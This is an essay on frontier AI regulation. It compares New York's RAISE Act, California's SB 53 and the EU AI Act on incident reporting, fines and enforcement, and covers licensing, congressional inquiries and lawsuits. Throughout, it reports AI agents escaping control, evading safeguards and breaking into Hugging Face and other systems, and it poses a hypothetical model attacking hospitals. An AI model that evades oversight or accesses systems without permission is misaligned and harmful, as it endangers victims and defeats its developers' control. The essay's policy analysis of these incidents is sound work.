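New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law but left some marked differences.

New York gives a lab 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the lab determines that one has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. California gives it 15 days from when it "discovers" the incident. At OpenAI in July 2026, staff fixed part of an outage without realising what their models were doing. A lab in that position could more easily argue in California than in New York that the reporting period had not yet started.

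New York also created a dedicated regulator, an office inside its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, for example to require more information after an incident. The large labs pay its costs.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a large lab from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the lab's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the lab can file it without passing a safety test. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a lab that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

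### The European Union

The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer calculations. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

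A code of practice published in July 2025 turns these duties into detailed steps. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

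The duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to withdraw the model from the European market. The power to order a withdrawal is the strongest in any of the three laws, but a lab that withdrew a model from Europe could still sell it in the United States or use it internally.

### A serious incident on a Monday

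Suppose a large lab learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 that one of its models has escaped its control and attacked computers at hospitals in New York and Munich. One patient is seriously injured, and others are in danger while the systems are down. The lab sells the model in both places and has signed the EU code.

| Deadline | Rule | Who must hear | What the lab must send |
|---|---|---|---|
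| Tuesday 12 January, 9 a.m. | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Police or another suitable safety authority | A warning that lives are at risk |
| Wednesday 13 January | EU code, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | AI Office | A first report |
| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | RAISE Act | New York's new office | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use |
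| Saturday 16 January | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | A first report, if not already sent |
| Tuesday 26 January | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same four items as in New York |

If the patient died, the EU code would allow at most ten days for that part of the report. It also requires regular updates until the lab has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The two states let a lab correct or add to its first report but do not require it to. So unless an official asked for more, California could receive only one short statement, two weeks after the attack.

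This example is simple because it involves an injury. Both state laws define a critical safety incident in four ways. Three require physical harm or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the model had broken into the same hospitals and copied their records without hurting anyone, the lab might not have to report it to either state.

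California's SB 53 was intended to give legislators evidence about AI risks. But when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, in the best-known AI incident of the year, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to prefer SB 53 to his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

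The EU code names cyberattacks, so it might have done better. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European reporting duty also has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. The paper points to two more cases from 2026, one involving the software repository RubyGems and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

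As a partial remedy, OpenAI has proposed requiring labs to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models bypassed during development or testing, if the models also accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data. This would help victims, but a lab can't give notice until it knows what its models have done, and OpenAI did not know when Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into.

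### Eight minutes of sales

Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about 24 minutes.

The fine is better compared with what a lab gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a lab's framework requires another week of tests before a release. At Anthropic's rate, a week's revenue is about $1.3 billion. If even 1% of that depended on releasing the model on time, skipping the tests would bring in $13 million at the risk of a $1 million fine.

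California can fine a lab separately for each violation. A lab that failed to report 80 incidents could owe $80 million, but Anthropic would earn that in under 11 hours.

European fines can be much larger, up to 3% of the previous year's revenue. Four quarters like Anthropic's third would bring in about $67 billion, and 3% of that is $2 billion. The actual limit would be lower because the company is growing fast and had less revenue the year before, but it would still be hard to dismiss as a routine expense.

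Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit can make a lab's internal documents public, alarm its customers and give its shareholders grounds to sue. Under the state laws, these consequences probably deter labs more than the fine does, but only if labs expect the attorney general to find out about violations and act.

### Enforcement so far

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no fines under it are publicly known, and there is no public count of the incidents labs have reported. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized totals until 2027.

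*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law has no systematic way to check whether labs comply, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The one major case so far fits that prediction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law in November 2026, after an attack that its victim had made public.

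New York is still hiring for DIGIT, its new AI oversight office. On 21 September, just over three months before the law takes effect, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, a technology lawyer, had run compliance at an AI security company. The office has since opened registration for large labs, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

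The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI unit on 17 November. The unit will investigate harms, enforce the law and help write policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Frontier labs will be only part of its work, since James (2026), in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, also lists data privacy, digital scams and online safety among its subjects.

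Neither state appears to have published a budget or a staff total for this work. The EU's AI Office is larger, with more than 125 employees in 2025, but it also has to promote the use of AI in Europe. It does not appear to have fined a frontier lab either, though it has had that power for only four months.

Money alone will not solve the staffing problem, because state agencies and AI labs compete for the same few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. States could at least share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

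### Should a lab need a licence?

None of the three laws requires a lab to have a licence. A licence would require a lab to get official approval before releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. Sam Altman suggested something similar to US senators in May 2023, when he called for an agency that could license the most capable models and revoke those licences.

The main argument for a licence is that it puts the burden of proof on the lab. An official in California who thinks a model is dangerous can do little under SB 53 unless the lab has broken a rule. Under a licensing system, the lab could not release the model until it had satisfied the official that it was safe. This matters most when the harm cannot be undone, as when a lab publishes the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon. A licence would also bind every lab, so a careful one would not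 lose customers by waiting.

Opponents of licensing can reply that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. Even METR, with unusual access to Anthropic, was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk than the one it found. A small licensing office might approve nearly everything and falsely reassure the public, or it might hold up useful models for reasons it could not defend. Established labs could also afford a long approval process more easily than new competitors could.

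Governments could abuse licensing power too. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, an administration that controlled licences could have threatened to keep the company's next model off the market. An independent commission, with a right of appeal to the courts, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

A more practical difficulty is that a licence for release would not have covered the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A useful licence would have to cover training or internal use, where officials know the least and labs have the most to hide from competitors.

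California is considering powers that reach this far. Newsom ordered new safety plans in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, and thereby revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

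- have the state, and not the companies, set minimum safety standards;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

Newsom has signed two laws that prepare for the testing. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. Most of the rest would need new legislation, and much depends on Newsom's successor because he leaves office in January 2027.

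An emergency shutdown power looks like a better first step than a full licence, because officials would only have to recognise a danger that had already appeared, rather than certify that none existed. But they would have to learn of the danger in time, and under the present definitions a lab might not have to report that one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

### Federal rules and the states

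The Trump administration wants one light set of national rules instead of state laws. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. In March 2026, the White House followed the order with recommendations for legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the order as part of a wider effort to remove obstacles to winning the AI race against China.

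A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court, or Congress has to pass a law that overrides the states. Congress has been reluctant to do so, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026, and New York was going ahead with registration.

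The White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, and that the strictest states should not set national policy. This objection has some merit, since California has about 12% of the country's people but its rules shape models that everyone uses. California seems to recognize the same problem within its borders, because SB 53 overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risk that its cities and counties have passed since the start of 2025.

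The state laws are fairly consistent so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those of California, New York and Illinois as sharing the same core elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A lab can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. Illinois's compulsory audits add a real cost, but a lab can comply with them without breaking another state's law.

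OpenAI called for compulsory national rules on 9 September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. The rules would apply to the few well-funded labs with the most capable models and become stricter as capabilities grew. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". He endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them.

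The proposal is a considerable change for OpenAI, whose president had helped fund a campaign against stricter AI laws. It would also suit the company commercially, because national rules would bind its rivals and spare it from tracking 50 state legislatures. Lehane wrote that harmonising the rules should not mean freezing them, but did not say whether states could still pass stricter laws once a federal law existed.

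A federal disclosure law could leave New York's stricter rules in place or override them. Suppose Congress copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. If the federal law set only a minimum, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If it also barred stricter state rules, labs would have 12 more days to report, and New York's new office would lose much of its purpose.

California and New York let their regulators accept a federal incident report in place of the state's own, provided the federal standard is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy, sent at the same time as the original. California's law does not require this, so its officials might have to learn of an incident from the federal government.

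## Congress, courts and citizens

Congress has passed no disclosure law for frontier labs, so members who wanted to know how OpenAI's models had come to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 had to write to the company.

### Letters to OpenAI

In July 2024, five senators asked Sam Altman how OpenAI was keeping its public promises on safety, after employees complained of rushed tests, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The 2026 requests were more detailed and came from both parties. A Republican subcommittee chairman and his Democratic counterpart asked for a briefing on 3 August, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Four longer sets of questions followed.

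| Date in 2026 | Senders | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, with 27 other House Democrats | Publish the logs of the attack and answer 23 questions | 24 August |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Answer seven questions | 24 September |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chairman | Answer 16 questions | 1 October |
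| 29 October | Casar and 19 other House Democrats | Answer 11 sets of questions and promise not to dismiss whistleblowers | 13 November |

The August letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), was the most thorough. Among other things, Casar and Matsui asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how dangerous OpenAI had judged them under its Preparedness Framework, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

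OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It pointed to a conference talk, a blog post, the work of METR and Redwood, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" and listed nine unresolved matters. OpenAI had not released the logs or named any government agency that it had told about the attack. In a footnote it had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but it did not describe them or say how many there were.

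Anthropic did no better with a similar letter. It did not fully answer most of the questions, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). For example, it did not say how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container.

A lab has a fair reason to withhold raw logs, which may contain working passwords or describe unfixed security flaws. It seems to have less reason to withhold a count of incidents, which would not help an attacker.

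Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI about its own oversight: when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. He also asked why OpenAI had released Astra, which the company itself said was harder to monitor, only weeks after its agents had been caught evading safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. In a public response to the senators who wrote the next day, a company spokesman said only that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

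The October letter was partly about the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

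They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast to release the models on time. Casar and Matsui had asked OpenAI about such warnings in August, and the lawmakers wrote that its reply had not mentioned this one. If the report is accurate, OpenAI omitted what was probably its most damaging answer, and Congress learned of the warning from the press.

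Lawmakers who depend on the press can also act on outdated information. In the same letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. If they meant the pause that began in September, it had ended four weeks before the letter, according to OpenAI's later account.

### What a subpoena would add

A company can legally ignore a letter from a member of Congress. A congressional committee, however, can issue a subpoena ordering a witness to produce documents or testify, and a witness who refuses can face prosecution for contempt or a lawsuit to enforce the order. A committee can also take testimony under oath. The federal law against false statements covers investigations that a committee has authorised, so it probably does not cover a misleading reply to a few individual members.

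Casar, Matsui and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party in 2026. Minority members cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Casar's group therefore also wrote to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking for hearings where the labs' chief executives would testify under oath.

Hawley, who was in the majority, did hold a hearing on 30 September. He invited Altman, who declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The senators instead heard from outsiders, including METR's president, Chris Painter, who testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face. The testimony was a useful public account of what the models did, but nobody was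 there to explain why OpenAI's managers had let the tests continue.

Casar asked for a count of such incidents but did not receive one. California's attorney general, Bonta, can subpoena the company, and his investigators learned of more than 80 incidents, though he says the list is still incomplete.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and their subpoena power, from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). A committee could then demand the August logs and the safety committee's records, but a determined company could still delay for months. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute for contempt, and it answers to a president who has so far encouraged the labs to police themselves.

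A subpoena also cannot stop a training run or a release. Congress would have to pass a law to do that. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced in September would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Suing to stop development

A judge can order a company to stop without waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

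The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue under this law over a breach of another. According to Swenson, the nonprofits allege that the labs endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. This allegation closely follows California's legal definition of a nuisance, an old concept that courts have applied to problems as different as foul smells and lead paint. The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include letting AI improve itself and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

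Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". It also lists things AI agents have already done, such as breaking into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The incidents are better evidence than the quotations, because unauthorised access to a computer is usually illegal, while an executive's guess about the future doesn't show that the company is breaking the law today.

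The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue, because private plaintiffs, unlike public prosecutors, can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation spends countering a business practice can count as a loss. The argument therefore has a real chance, though the labs will presumably reply that these groups campaign against dangerous products anyway.

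Under this law, private plaintiffs can ask for their money back or for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. They cannot win damages or fines. A judge can grant an injunction before trial if the plaintiffs seem likely to win and waiting would do more harm than the order would.

A freeze on frontier AI would still be an extraordinary order for one state judge to make. The judge would have to define what counts as a new model, find someone able to check that the labs complied, and weigh the benefits lost to the freeze, knowing that foreign labs would carry on. California courts can decline cases under this law when deciding them would mean making complex economic policy.

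A narrower suit looks more promising. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups that reviewed OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A judge could grant such an order without deciding how fast AI should advance. OpenAI would then risk punishment for contempt of court if its agents broke into someone else's system again, and would have a stronger reason to delay a test that it could not contain.

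Lawsuits can also discourage labs from slowing down. In September another plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under antitrust law, claiming that they had coordinated to slow AI development and so harmed paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Labs that agree to wait may therefore need government approval, which is one practical reason for the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories to have addressed their government.

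### Suing after the harm

Most lawsuits against AI companies concern harm that has already happened. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press that October, says the states' main claim is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

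These cases are more conventional than the attempt to freeze development, because courts have long dealt with companies that mislead customers. State consumer laws generally let an attorney general seek fines and changes to the product. For ChatGPT, those changes could include stricter age checks or a duty to end certain conversations. The cases would not give the states a say over which model OpenAI trains next.

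Liability is also meant to prevent harm, by making companies expect to pay for it. This works reasonably well when the company can afford the damages. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If the release would earn $2 billion, the lab gains by going ahead, even though the expected damage is five times what it would earn.

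Insurance would help only up to a point. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's November stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry can cover.

For smaller accidents, Congress could make the threat of liability more credible. Hawley put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who testified at the hearing, said that existing negligence, product liability and consumer laws might offer some ways to hold companies to account. But he told Tech Policy Press that relying on them would mean "a lot of confusing case law", and that a clearer law would be better. Criminal laws usually require proof that a person intended the act, which is difficult when an AI agent chose it. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for injuries, deaths and damage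 to critical infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove that the lab was careless, which is hard without access to its records.

Lawsuits can also uncover evidence. Musk's suit against OpenAI failed, but it produced more sworn testimony about the company's Safety and Security Committee than Congress has obtained.

### Asking the public

Labs have sometimes asked ordinary people for their views. In a 2023 exercise run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, participants voted on short statements and added their own through an online tool called Polis. Anthropic reported that 1,094 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions, and Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles. When it released its commercial model Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said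 it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. One team, Konya and colleagues, described its work in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Members of the US public discussed how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information and questions about wars. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft rules, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final rules, including at least 70% of every demographic group the team measured and of both main political parties. Each round took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000.

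OpenAI paid for these experiments but did not agree to be bound by their results. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and changed some of its written rules in response. Again, the company decided which suggestions to accept.

No citizens' assembly appears to have had any authority over a frontier lab in 2025 or 2026. In 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised the nearest equivalent, an industry forum with companies including Meta and Cohere, where members of the public discussed how AI agents should behave. Landemore's assembly for all of humanity is still a proposal.

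None of these exercises produced a binding decision on whether a lab should train or release a model, nor could they have, because the organisers asked only how a model should behave once it existed. If a careful process takes two weeks and $10,000, cost and time are weak reasons not to ask about training and release. Secrecy is a stronger reason, since a lab cannot show hundreds of strangers the details of an unreleased model's hacking abilities. But an assembly could work from an auditor's summary, or decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

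Participants in a citizens' assembly would also need some assurance that their verdict counted. Ireland's assembly on abortion, with 99 members of the public, had no power to change the law, but parliament had undertaken to respond to its recommendations, and a referendum followed in 2018. A lab could similarly promise to follow an assembly's verdict or publish its board's reasons for refusing.

Opinion polls suggest that the public would not leave oversight of AI to the government alone. In *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In a Gallup survey from the same year, 72% chose independent experts to test AI systems for safety, far more than chose either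 the government or the companies.

Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but that finding does not show whom they would trust to slow it down. Pollsters have rarely asked about a lab's board or employees, perhaps because few people know that either has a say.
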